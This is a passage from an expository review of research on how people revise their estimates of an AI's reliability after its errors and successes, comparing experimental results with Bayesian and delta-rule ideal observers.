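The slope does limit how strongly a person can react to an error. If successes never lower this person's belief, a slope of 0.5 means that an error lowers it by at most 10 points, less than the ideal 16. More generally, if m is the starting belief, the response to an error is at most 0.5/m times the ideal response, so only people who expect the AI to be right less than half the time can overreact to errors. But this limit applies to people with the same prior, and when a slope is pooled over 240 people, some of them could still overreact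 strongly to errors.

Biswas and colleagues did not publish separate slopes for errors and successes. Their reanalysis included a model with one slope for ideal rises and another for ideal drops, which was the best of 18 models for 21 of 656 belief sequences. This shows that ten trials rarely justified the extra slope, but not whether the two slopes differed. The data are online, so other researchers could estimate both slopes.

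Economists have made this comparison in other settings. *Belief updating* reports that people in an experiment on purely financial decisions did not give good news more weight than bad. Their average response was close to the Bayesian one, but individuals differed substantially. An average near the ideal can therefore hide people who err in opposite directions, and so can an average of one half.

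### Whether beliefs should reset between tasks

For the experiment's other benchmark, Biswas and colleagues assumed that a rational user would start afresh when the same AI began a new task, because the tasks were unrelated. But for every 10 points higher people's final belief was in one task, their opening belief in the next was 3.0 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler regression. The researchers took this as evidence of irrational inertia.

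Part of this link may reflect general optimism about AI rather than carryover, since some people give high numbers in every task. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation had opening beliefs about 8 points higher on average. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the carryover fell to 0.4 points per 10 and was no longer statistically significant.

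But that estimate is probably too low. It is based on whether people whose final belief rose from the first task to the second also had a rise in opening belief from the second to the third. Someone who happens to start the second task unusually high will tend to finish it high, and to start the third task lower than they started the second. This makes carryover look smaller than it is.

The random task order provides a cleaner test, because general optimism cannot affect which task comes first. People did carry something over, since each additional 10 points of actual AI accuracy in one task raised their opening belief in the next by 0.9 points. Going from the grammar task's 30% accuracy to the picture task's 90% would therefore raise it by about 5 points. Expressing this carryover as a share of people's final belief would require knowing how far the AI's accuracy had moved that belief.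 If it had moved by 20 points, for example, the carryover would be 2.6 points for every 10 points of difference in final belief.

Starting afresh is ideal only for someone who believes that an AI's abilities in different tasks are unrelated. Suppose a user expects 60% accuracy from an unfamiliar AI in any task. They think there is a 30% chance that its reliability in a new task is the same as in the old one, and a 70% chance that the two are unrelated. By Bayes' rule, their opening belief should be

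0.3 × final belief in the old task + 0.7 × 60%

If they finished the old task at 40%, they should start the new one at 54%, and if they finished at 80%, they should start at 66%. A difference of 40 points becomes 12, or 3 points per 10, which matches the main analysis. In a linear model like this one, the ideal carryover for someone equally uncertain about both reliabilities equals the correlation they expect between the two. If they expect a correlation of 0.8, they should carry over 8 points per 10, so carrying over 3 is too little.

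Carryover made beliefs less accurate in this experiment. Each participant did one task at each AI accuracy level (30%, 60% and 90%), so the remaining two tasks averaged 45% after a first task at 90%, and 75% after a first task at 30%. High accuracy on the first task was therefore a reason to expect lower accuracy on the next. But only someone who knew the design could have reasoned this way, and an ideal observer must be given the same information as the participants.

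Other evidence suggests that people do consider how similar tasks are. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, showed 32 people a robot that either succeeded at two household tasks or failed at both, and ran a similar test with a simulated self-driving car. Before and after seeing the machine perform, participants rated how much they trusted it to do other tasks. Their ratings changed more for tasks of the same kind, such as picking up a different object, than for tasks of another kind, such as moving around a room.

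Ratings for the other kind of task also changed, which Soh and colleagues interpreted as a weaker transfer of trust. This is less certain, because they measured the size of each change but not its direction, so random variation in the ratings would also look like transfer. They also built a model that uses Bayes' rule to spread evidence from one task to others according to their similarity, and it predicted trust in new tasks better than existing models did. An observer of this kind would reset its trust completely between tasks only if it treated them as unrelated.

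To judge whether people carry over too much, researchers would need to know what correlation those people expect. Researchers could ask them before any task begins, using the same kind of hypothetical question that reveals prior strength. For example, if the AI got nine of ten grammar questions right, how likely would it be to get a travel question right, and what if it got only three right?

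## When the AI's reliability may have changed

The counting observer gives an error from last year the same weight as an error from this morning. But the system's reliability may have changed since then, because the provider has replaced the model or the input is different. An observer who allows for such changes should give recent outcomes more weight.

Psychologists call the stronger influence of recent outcomes a recency effect. A person who shows it is overreacting to the latest mistake if the benchmark is the counting observer, but may be learning well if the benchmark is an observer who expects the AI's reliability to change.

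### An observer that expects changes

Take the assistant with a better version that is right 95% of the time and a worse one that is right 45% of the time. Suppose the provider may now swap one version for the other between any two answers, with a probability of 5%. Statisticians call the moment of such a swap a change point. After each answer, the observer applies Bayes' rule as before, multiplying the odds in favour of the better version by 1/11 for an error or 19/9 for a success. It then allows for a swap before the next answer:

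chance of better version next = 0.95 × chance now + 0.05 × (1 − chance now)

During a long run of correct answers, this chance levels off at about 91% and the expected reliability at 90%, because a swap is always possible. One error then lowers the chance to 48% and the expected reliability to 69%. A second error in a row lowers the expected reliability to 51%.

If the provider never swaps the versions, an observer with the same record should react much less to an error. An observer who starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the better version and sees 20 correct answers reaches odds of about 28 million to 1. A single error then leaves the expected reliability at 95%, and it would take eight errors in a row to make the worse version more likely.

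A user whose estimate drops from 90% to 70% after an error ends a long run of successes has therefore reacted almost perfectly if swaps are this common, but has overreacted badly if they never happen. If the chance of a swap is 1%, the ideal estimate falls from 94% to 86%.

### Learning rules with a constant rate

The exact calculation becomes laborious when reliability can take any value. A much simpler method is the delta rule:

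new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

This is the counting observer's trial-by-trial formula with a learning rate, α, that stays constant instead of shrinking. If α is 0.1, an error lowers an estimate of 90% to 81%, whether the error is the first outcome or the thousandth. An outcome loses a tenth of its remaining weight each time a new one arrives, so an outcome from ten answers ago counts about a third as much as the latest.

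Yu and Cohen, in *Sequential effects*, showed that weighting of this kind can come close to ideal learning. Their observer believes that a probability stays the same from one trial to the next with probability s, and otherwise takes a new random value. Its predictions are approximately

next prediction ≈ ½(1 − s) + ⅓s × outcome + ⅔s × last prediction

The weight of past outcomes therefore shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each new outcome, as in the delta rule. Yu and Cohen compared this observer with six people who pressed one of two buttons depending on which symbol appeared. The symbols came in random order, yet people responded faster when a recent pattern continued. This effect was as strong in the second half of the experiment as in the first, whereas an observer who believed in a fixed probability would have lost most of it by then. The observer that best matched people's responses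 expected a change on 23% of trials.

The approximation gets worse when changes are rare, as they probably are for most AI products. A low learning rate then adapts too slowly after a change, while a high one makes the estimate jump about between changes. A better rule raises the learning rate when a change seems likely. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives one version:

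learning rate = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

Here Ω is the probability that a change has just happened, and τ reflects how uncertain the learner was before the latest outcome. If a change is certain, the learning rate is 1 and the old estimate gets no weight.

That formula comes from a task in which the outcomes were numbers between 0 and 300, so one number far from the expected value could make a change almost certain. A wrong answer from an AI is much weaker evidence. Suppose that an AI is right 90% of the time, that a change comes once in 40 answers on average, and that after a change the next answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. An error then raises the probability that a change has just happened from 2.5% to

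(0.025 × 0.5)/(0.025 × 0.5 + 0.975 × 0.1) = 11%

An ideal observer of right and wrong answers would therefore usually need several errors close together before it discarded a good record.

Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, found that a combination of a few delta rules with different rates can approximate the full Bayesian solution. In a 2018 *Correction*, they fixed an error that changed some of their results. The simplest combination is a two-speed delta rule, which keeps a slow and a fast estimate. The person reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, and then reports the fast one.

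### Eight models of how people judged a ship classifier

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) tested such rules against people's stated beliefs. The data came from three experiments by Jack Hutchinson and the same team. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) describes two of them. The analysis covered 240 students in eight conditions, after the researchers excluded 20 who did not seem to engage with the reliability question.

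Each student classified 120 or 160 ships. For each ship, they chose one of six types, saw an automated recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and learned the right answer. They then used a slider to state the probability that the automation's next classification would be correct. The slider returned to 50% before each report, so leaving it alone did not repeat the previous answer. This removes one possible cause of unchanged reports, but it may have pulled some reports towards 50%.

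In seven conditions, the automation's reliability shifted without warning. Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each person's reports:

- a counting observer with an adjustable prior
- a simple delta rule
- a two-speed delta rule
- recall of a single past outcome, usually a recent one
- recall of either the latest outcome or the average of all outcomes
- recall of what had followed the same short pattern of successes and errors before
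- an estimate that restarts from recent outcomes once there is enough evidence of a change
- a constant estimate, with no learning

A model with more adjustable parameters can fit almost any data better, so the researchers compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which penalises each parameter:

BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, N is the number of reports, and L is the probability of the reports under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower BIC is better. With 160 reports, each parameter adds about 5 points. The two-speed rule has two more parameters than the simple delta rule, so it gets a lower BIC only if its better fit to a person's reports subtracts more than about 10 points.

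Strickland and colleagues summed participants' scores within each of eight conditions, and the two-speed rule ranked first in seven. In the remaining condition, it ranked second to recall of a single outcome, but it ranked first when the researchers excluded one participant with unusual reports. One participant can change the ranking because there is no limit on how much each person contributes to the sum.

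The researchers also looked for the best model of each individual. They counted a result as clear if the data favoured one model over the next best by a factor of at least 3.2, which takes a BIC gap of only 2.3 points. By this lenient standard, they could classify 83% of participants. The table shows the percentage of these people whom three of the models described best:

| Reliability in successive sets of 40 ships | Two-speed rule | Counting observer | No learning |
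|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 75%, 75% | 42 | 3 | 21 |
| 60%, 75%, 75% | 37 | 0 | 30 |
| 95%, 55%, 95%, 55% | 37 | 0 | 7 |
| 55%, 95%, 55%, 95% | 22 | 0 | 17 |
| 75% throughout | 26 | 4 | 13 |
| 90%, 30%, 90%, 90% | 17 | 9 | 4 |
| 90%, 50%, 90%, 90% | 48 | 0 | 26 |
| 90%, 70%, 90%, 90% | 21 | 0 | 47 |

The counting observer was clearly best for only 0% to 9% of classifiable people, depending on the condition. It did poorly because people's reports depended heavily on the latest outcome. The researchers fitted its prior to each person, so the poor result was not due to assuming the wrong starting belief.

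The model with no learning was best for 4% to 47% of participants, depending on the condition. (The paper's text gives 7% as the lower end, but its table includes a condition with 4%.) The 47% comes from the condition with the smallest drop in reliability, where giving the same report throughout was not a bad policy. The researchers had told these participants that the automation's past record showed 90% reliability, and it was right for 85% of the ships overall.

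### What the two-speed rule predicts after an error

People's reports depended strongly on the latest outcome but also followed the automation's reliability over dozens of ships. Strickland and colleagues found that a simple delta rule could not reproduce both patterns. The best-fitting learning rate was too low to explain the effect of the latest outcome, and a higher rate worsened the fit over longer periods.

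The average parameters in the condition that began at 90% reliability show how the two-speed rule solves this problem. The slow rate was 0.03, the fast rate 0.35 and the threshold 0.31. Suppose both estimates start at 0.90. After one error, they are

slow: 0.90 − 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.873

fast: 0.90 − 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.585

The difference is 0.288, just under the threshold, so the person reports the slow estimate, 0.87. A second error lowers the slow estimate to 0.847 and the fast one to 0.380. The difference is now 0.467, so the person reports the fast estimate, 0.38. If the next answer is correct, the difference falls to 0.254, and the person goes back to reporting the slow estimate, now 0.85.

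| | Start | After one error | After a second error | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-speed rule | 90% | 87% | 38% | 85% |
| Ideal observer, two versions, 5% chance of a swap | 90% | 69% | 51% | 58% |
| Counting observer, prior strength 10 | 90% | 82% | 75% | 77% |

The same person would seem to underreact to the first error and overreact to the second by either ideal observer's standard. A study that measured only the response to a single error would miss the overreaction. However, the sharp jumps come from using average parameters, and individual participants had different thresholds and reported with some random variation.

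The slow estimate also helps to explain why bad experiences last. Hutchinson and colleagues found that a period of low reliability reduced people's estimates during a later period of high reliability. If reliability rises from 55% to 95%, a slow estimate that starts at 55% will reach only 83% after 40 more ships. A counting observer that began with a weak prior and saw 40 ships at 55% and then 40 at 95% would be slower still, with an estimate of 75%. Lasting distrust is therefore evidence of overreaction only if the benchmark is an observer who had good reason to expect a change.

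### When reliability is constant but nobody says so

In one condition, the automation was right for 75% of ships throughout. The counting observer described the reports worse than a flat line did, with a total BIC 141 points higher, even though its assumption of fixed reliability was true. With a very strong prior, the counting observer can imitate the flat line, but it has one extra parameter. For roughly 30 people, the BIC penalty for that parameter alone would be about 150 points, so the observer's gradual learning seems to have explained almost nothing.

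This does not make the participants irrational, because they didn't know that the reliability was constant. Schüür, Tam and Maloney (2013), in *Learning Patterns in Noise*, call such behaviour "conditionally rational", meaning that it follows sensibly from a mistaken but reasonable belief about the environment. They trained 25 people on a task in which the chance that a stimulus would repeat changed on 18% of trials, and they announced each change. One group mostly saw high chances of repetition, and the other mostly low ones. When both groups returned to a random sequence with fixed probabilities, their response times differed in the direction of their training. This shows that beliefs about the environment affect how people read a random sequence. However, the training changed which pattern people expected, and the experiment did not test whether a belief in change causes the recency effect.

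A fair benchmark for the constant condition would be an observer who starts with some uncertainty about how often the reliability changes and learns this from the record. This observer's recency effect should weaken as evidence of stability builds up, but 160 ships may not be enough to remove it. Yu and Cohen used 5,000 observations when they simulated observers who had to learn the rate of change from a sequence of binary outcomes.

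Researchers would still need a basis for the starting belief about change. They could ask participants how likely they think the automation is to get better or worse during the session. They could also tell one group that the software will stay the same and another that an update may arrive at any time. If a belief in change causes the recency effect, the first group should show much less of it.

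Some of the effect would probably remain. In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* (Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues, 2024), people predicted which of two rods lightning would strike. The probability stayed constant within each block of trials, and the researchers presented each new block as a different town. Participants watched 200 strikes before they predicted the next 200, yet their predictions still leaned towards the rod that lightning had just struck. In most cases, predictions did not differ significantly between the first and second halves of the 200 predictions.

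Prat-Carrabin and colleagues explain this by the mental effort of holding precise beliefs. To save effort, people let old evidence fade, so their estimate never settles. Nobody had told the participants that the probability was constant within a town, so they may have mistakenly believed it was changing. But the effort model also reproduced a less obvious pattern, in which predictions leaned away from outcomes further in the past. Both explanations lead to something like a delta rule, so a good fit by a delta rule is not enough to distinguish a sensible belief in change from a limit on memory or attention.

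For the same reason, the two-speed rule's fit, the best of the eight models, does not show that people are optimal. Strickland and colleagues chose the rule's learning rates and threshold to match people's reports, without calculating which values would have predicted the automation's performance best. They also did not test a full Bayesian observer that expects changes.

An observer who learns how stable the automation is should react less to recent outcomes when reliability is constant than when it swings between 95% and 55%. The fitted values give some reason to doubt that participants did this. The average fast learning rate was 0.44 in the constant condition, and 0.35 and 0.44 in the two conditions with swings. The thresholds were similar too. Participants either did not adjust to the rate of change or had too little time to discover it.

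The researchers fixed the number of correct recommendations in each set of ten ships, so each error left fewer errors for the rest of the set. In a set with eight correct recommendations, an error on the first ship meant that eight of the other nine (89%) would be correct, while a success meant that only seven (78%) would be. Someone who knew this should have become more confident after an error, which is the opposite of a recency effect. Participants did not know it, but their recency effect still made their predictions for the next few ships worse.

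### Early and late errors

The two kinds of observer also differ in whether the timing of an error affects their estimates. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in 14 answers. The counting observer reaches the same estimate wherever the mistake falls. The observer of the two-version assistant, with a 5% chance of a swap, ends with an estimate of about 90% if the mistake comes first and 69% if it comes last.

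*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with this structure. Its 364 participants watched an AI classify 14 images, either as a security risk in a military setting or as harmful to children on social media. The AI either made no mistake or raised one false alarm, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale.

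Average trust was 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one. The effect of timing was still statistically significant when Freel and colleagues left out participants who saw no error (p = 0.047), but it was small and depended on the kind of mistake. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious false alarm came last, and was 3.35 when a minor one came last. The researchers list significant differences between pairs of conditions, but none is between an early and a late error of the same severity.

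This is weak evidence for a recency effect. Because it comes from trust ratings, it cannot show whether the effect was too large. A serious mistake may also reduce trust because of the harm it could do, even if the person's estimate of the AI's accuracy stays the same.

### Whether an AI's streak should continue

An observer who expects the AI's reliability to change should give more weight to recent successes, because the AI may have improved. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested how people respond to the order of an AI's outcomes. They showed 900 people 24 sequences of eight successes and failures and analysed the answers of 810, after excluding the fastest and slowest. Some participants learned that the sequences came from an AI predicting share prices, others from a human forecaster, and others from dice. For each sequence, participants decided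 whether to count on the next outcome being a success and could earn a bonus for being right.

People were more likely to count on another success after a sequence of mostly successes than after one of mostly failures, by 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the human and 30 for the dice. The difference between the AI and the human was significant in a regression but not in a simpler test.

Herold and colleagues isolated the effect of order by comparing sequences with their mirror images, such as one that ended with four successes in a row and one that began with them. For the AI and the human, order made almost no difference on average. For the dice, people were about 14 points less likely to count on a success when the successes had come late. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance will even things out. In the regression, people also showed a slight expectation of reversal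 for the AI.

These results may not contradict the strong recency effect in the ship experiments, because a yes-or-no choice can hide such an effect. For example, a delta rule that starts at 50% with a learning rate of 0.2 ends at 78% after success, failure, success, failure and then four successes. With the same outcomes in reverse order, it ends at 65%. Someone who followed this rule would count on a success both times, so the experiment would record no effect of order even though the estimates differ by 13 points.

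The slight expectation of reversal is harder to reconcile with a recency effect, because a delta rule can only make recent successes more encouraging. How people saw the outcomes may have mattered. Participants in the ship experiments saw one outcome at a time and revised a probability after each, while Herold and colleagues showed all eight outcomes at once. Herold and colleagues also told participants that the same AI model had made all the predictions in a sequence, so they had less reason to suspect a change.

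## What an error reveals depends on the task and the AI's stated confidence

The ideal observers described so far may discount an old error, but they treat two errors of the same age alike. Few users would do so, because an error on a school arithmetic problem looks worse than a failure on a research problem, and a confident wrong answer looks worse than a tentative one. An ideal observer can make the same distinctions if its likelihood depends on the task's difficulty and the AI's stated confidence as well as on whether the answer was right.

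### Ability and difficulty

Organisations that run school tests often score them with item response theory, which treats each result as the joint product of a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty. In its simplest form,

odds of a correct answer = ability / difficulty

Take the assistant with two versions again, and give ordinary questions a difficulty of 1. The better version is right 95% of the time on these, which is odds of 19 to 1, so its ability is 19. The worse version is right 45% of the time, so its ability is about 0.82. An easy question with a difficulty of 0.1 multiplies both versions' odds by ten, and a hard one with a difficulty of 10 divides them by ten. The last two columns show what a user who starts out 90% sure of having the better version should then expect on ordinary questions:

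| Question | Better version right | Worse version right | Estimate after an error | Estimate after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.5% | 89.1% | 60.1% | 90.5% |
| Ordinary | 95% | 45% | 67.5% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 65.5% | 7.6% | 83.5% | 94.4% |

An error on an easy question lowers the estimate by 30 points, while an error on a hard one lowers it by less than 7. This is because the worse version makes about 21 times as many errors as the better one on easy questions, but only 2.7 times as many on hard ones, where even the better version often fails. A success is most informative when the question is hard.

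However, random faults can make errors on easy questions less informative than errors on ordinary ones. Suppose a software fault garbles 1% of answers from either version, whatever the question. After an error on an easy question, the chance that the user has the better version is 54%, compared with 30% without the fault. After an error on an ordinary question, it is 49%, so the ordinary error is slightly stronger evidence against the better version. This happens because the fault causes about two-thirds of the better version's errors on easy questions, and these errors are unrelated to ability.

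The formula also assumes that one number describes an AI's ability in every subject. People seem to come closer to assuming this about AI than about other people. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people estimate how many trivia questions a language model or another person would get right in four subjects, including art history and maths. Participants expected the AI to do better than the human on average and to vary less from one type of question to another. An ideal observer with these beliefs that saw the AI fail at art history would also lower its estimate of the AI's ability in maths, much like the carryover between tasks in Biswas and colleagues' experiment.

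### Whose difficulty counts

A question that is easy for people may not be easy for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people nevertheless judge AI by human difficulty, a tendency they call human projection. In their model,

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). The person then updates by Bayes' rule, using a general version of the ability and difficulty model. (Dreyfuss and Raux print their condition on failures the wrong way round. As written, it would make failures on hard tasks the more damaging, but their prediction requires the opposite, which the simple formula above satisfies.)

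They tested this with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured a problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The AI was the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which later models have surpassed. It solved 82% of the problems, and human difficulty explained almost none of the variation in its success (an R² of 0.002). It failed on roughly a fifth of the problems at every level, including those that almost every adult could solve.

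Participants estimated the probability that ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, had solved particular problems. The 911 people who judged ChatGPT expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Their estimates fell by 0.32 points for each additional percentage point of human difficulty, compared with 0.65 points among the 222 people who judged humans. The flatter slope for ChatGPT may simply reflect a belief that machines are good at maths, since the most optimistic tenth of those judging humans had a similar slope of 0.35. It does not necessarily mean that people only partly applied their sense of human difficulty to ChatGPT.

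Dreyfuss and Raux measured how people updated by first asking them to estimate an agent's performance on a hard problem. They then showed people how the same agent had done on another problem, which was very easy or very hard, and asked for the first estimate again. This analysis covered 809 people judging ChatGPT and 231 judging humans. After a failure, beliefs about ChatGPT fell by 0.076 points less for each additional point of difficulty in the failed problem, and beliefs about humans fell by 0.159 points less. Easy and hard failures differed by 68 points of difficulty on average, so an easy failure lowered beliefs about ChatGPT by about 5 points more than a hard one did, and beliefs about humans by about 11 points more. The difference between these two figures is within the margin of error.

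Difficulty had a larger effect after successes. By the same calculation, a hard success raised beliefs about ChatGPT by about 13 points more than an easy one did. But participants always predicted performance on a hard problem, and they may have thought that success on one hard problem was directly relevant to another, without inferring anything about overall ability. After failures, this similarity works against projection, because it makes a hard failure more relevant than an easy one. The smaller effect after failures is therefore better evidence that people treat easy mistakes as signs of low ability.

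### What people should have inferred

Dreyfuss and Raux compare participants with someone who knows that ChatGPT does not reason as people do, and who therefore responds only to whether it succeeded. A failure on an easy task should lower this person's estimate as much as a failure on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux did not calculate by how much, so participants may have reacted too strongly to failures on easy tasks, too weakly to failures on hard ones, or both.

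It is also uncertain that people should react equally to easy and hard failures. A likelihood ratio compares the systems that the AI might be, and the record of ChatGPT 3.5 describes only one. Suppose a user thinks that an unfamiliar AI is either strong, failing on 2% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, or weak, failing on 20% of both. Like ChatGPT 3.5, the weak AI is equally accurate on problems that humans find easy and hard. An easy failure is ten times as likely from the weak AI as from the strong one, while a hard failure is only twice as likely. This user should react more to the easy failure, even without any projection. To show that participants were wrong to do so, researchers would need failure rates from a range of AI systems.

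The same question arises in Dreyfuss and Raux's other test of reactions to errors, which used a real chatbot on a parenting website. The chatbot matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it gives a good answer to a different question. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which users asked the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers. Parents estimated how likely a reasonable person would be to make each misunderstanding, and in each pair they judged one more reasonable than the other. For example, when a user wants to know which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food.

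In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents read three useful exchanges with a chatbot and then two useless ones. In the useless exchanges, 451 participants saw the more reasonable mistakes and 454 saw the less reasonable ones. After each exchange, participants estimated the chance that the chatbot would answer a random parenting question correctly and rated their trust from 1 to 7. The less reasonable mistakes caused an 80% larger fall in the estimates and a 75% larger fall in trust. They also made participants less likely to choose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles (39% against 49%). Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who saw the less reasonable mistakes used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of those who saw the more reasonable ones, a difference of only about nine people.

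Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the extra fall was unwarranted because the chatbot is highly accurate overall and does not measure similarity as people do. This shows that users ended up with inaccurate beliefs, but a user who does not yet know the chatbot's accuracy has to consider what kind of chatbot would make such a mistake. If poor matching systems confuse car seats with baby food more often than good ones do, the stranger answer is evidence of a poor system. How useless the answer is to the person who asked does not determine how much it reveals about the next answer.

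### How people could have known

These participants may have drawn conclusions that did not follow from their own assumptions, or they may have reasoned well from a wrong assumption about difficulty. The maths experiment fits the second explanation at least as well as the first, since its results are in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts for someone who projects. Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether projection is an error. They point out that a typical user knows little about how an AI works, and that human performance may be a sensible starting point.

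Participants in the maths experiment saw only one answer before they revised their estimate, so they had no real opportunity to discover that their expectations of ChatGPT were wrong. They expected it to get 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest right, but it got about 82% of both. An observer who saw equal numbers of easy and hard problems would need about 46 answers on average before the evidence favoured the real pattern over the expected one by 10 to 1.

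In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would solve a final set of each type. The best choice was to use the AI only for the hard problems. The researchers introduced the AI to some participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if being typed, and to others as a black box.

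Of the 59 people who worked with "Morgan", 34% ended up using the AI for both types of problem, compared with 15% of the 58 who worked with the black box. This mistake does not by itself show that someone's assumptions about the AI were wrong. Even if a person gave half of the 30 easy problems to each side, there was more than a one-in-four chance that the AI would do at least as well as the humans by luck. But luck should affect both groups alike, so the gap between them suggests that a human-like presentation changed what people assumed. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations, though the gap remained about as large after the researchers controlled for this. People also made the best choice more often with the black box (73% against 55%), but an earlier sample of 309 people showed no such improvement. In the later sample, the researchers had labelled the problems as grade-school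 or high-school level.

More evidence would not help someone who is certain that AI ability follows human difficulty (full projection). They must rank the AI either above humans on both types of problem or below them on both. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, with this belief, using the AI for only one type is never a stable outcome, even when it is the best policy. Someone who stops using the AI entirely also stops seeing its results, so they can remain pessimistic indefinitely.

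### When the pattern is in plain view

A more recent experiment made the AI's pattern of errors easier to see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams, arranged roughly from simplest to most complex or the reverse. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn 50 cents.

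More errors reduced the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on simple diagrams reduced it by only about 1 cent more than errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This does not contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, because Anthis and colleagues designed their experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents, and someone who bids the expected reward would lower the bid by only about 2.5 cents for a 5-point fall in the estimate. Errors on simple diagrams did cause a significantly larger fall in how useful people said they expected AI to be when surveyed.

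An ideal observer might also have made the same average bid in both conditions. Some people saw the tool fail on the five simplest diagrams and succeed on the five most complex. If the tool is always at least as likely to succeed on a simple diagram as on a complex one, the probability of this result is at most 1 in 1,024. An observer who initially gave even a 1% chance to the rule "fails on simple diagrams, succeeds on complex ones" would now favour it by about 10 to 1. That observer should bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, and the average across both could stay the same. Separate bids for simple and complex diagrams would therefore better test whether people stop using human difficulty to predict the tool's success when the evidence is against it.

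### What an AI's confidence is worth

Many AI systems state how confident they are, which also affects what an error reveals. *Learning to Trust* tested whether people can learn how an AI's stated confidence relates to its accuracy. On each of 50 trials, its 200 participants watched moving dots for one second. An AI then named the more numerous colour and gave its confidence to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour and the AI was right half the time, so only its confidence could help participants judge its answers.

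Each participant worked with one of four AIs. The standard AI typically stated 73% confidence when it was right and 27% when it was wrong. The overconfident one stated 88% and 50%, and the underconfident one 50% and 12%. The fourth AI reversed the standard pattern, stating 27% confidence when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. By the last ten trials, participants judged 86% to 88% of answers correctly with the first three AIs and 69% with the reversed one.

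*Learning to Trust* describes a participant's beliefs with two numbers, baseline trust (b) and sensitivity to confidence (w):

log odds that the AI is right = b + w × log odds of its stated confidence

After each answer, b and w change in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. The model gives each of them one learning rate for successes and another for errors. The higher rate for baseline trust after errors by the overconfident AI, mentioned earlier, is one of these. For the underconfident AI, the asymmetry is reversed, and in both cases the rates for sensitivity run the opposite way:

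| | Overconfident AI | Underconfident AI |
|---|---|---|
| Typical stated confidence when right | 88% | 50% |
| Typical stated confidence when wrong | 50% | 12% |
| Baseline trust: rate after a success | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Baseline trust: rate after an error | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Sensitivity: rate after a success | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Sensitivity: rate after an error | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The full effect of an outcome depends on both rates combined. When the overconfident AI states 90% confidence, a success changes the participant's judgment of the next such answer about four times as much as an equally surprising error does. The rates for baseline trust alone might suggest the opposite, that people generally learned more from this AI's errors than from its successes.

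*Learning to Trust* interprets the asymmetries as a sign that people give priority to the most informative outcomes, and argues that a highly confident AI's errors are the most informative. An ideal learner could plausibly show asymmetries in the same direction, but perhaps for a different reason. The overconfident AI's errors typically came with 50% confidence. The log odds of 50% are zero, so sensitivity has no effect in the formula and a surprise at that level can only be due to baseline trust. A surprise at 88% could be due to either baseline trust or sensitivity. An ideal learner would therefore probably attribute the errors mainly to baseline trust and the successes partly to sensitivity, as participants did. With the underconfident AI, the successes typically came with 50% confidence instead, and the rates are reversed accordingly.

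Whether the rates were close to optimal in size is unknown, because the paper did not compute an ideal learner. It does mention an ideal observer who could judge 97% of answers correctly, but that observer already knows how each AI's confidence relates to its accuracy. For the overconfident AI, the observer's formula works out as

log odds that the AI is right = −8 + 8 × log odds of its stated confidence

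By the last trial with the overconfident AI, participants' average values were about −1.9 for baseline trust and 2.8 for sensitivity. They therefore started to believe it at a stated confidence of about 66%, close to the ideal 73%. They started to believe the underconfident AI at about 29%, close to the ideal 27%. But their judgments changed much less sharply around these thresholds than the ideal observer's would.

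This could be underreaction, but inattentive answers would also make the change look more gradual, and nobody could learn the exact formula from 50 trials. Researchers could settle the question by giving the same trials to a simulated ideal learner, fitting the same model to its answers and comparing its learning rates with the participants'.

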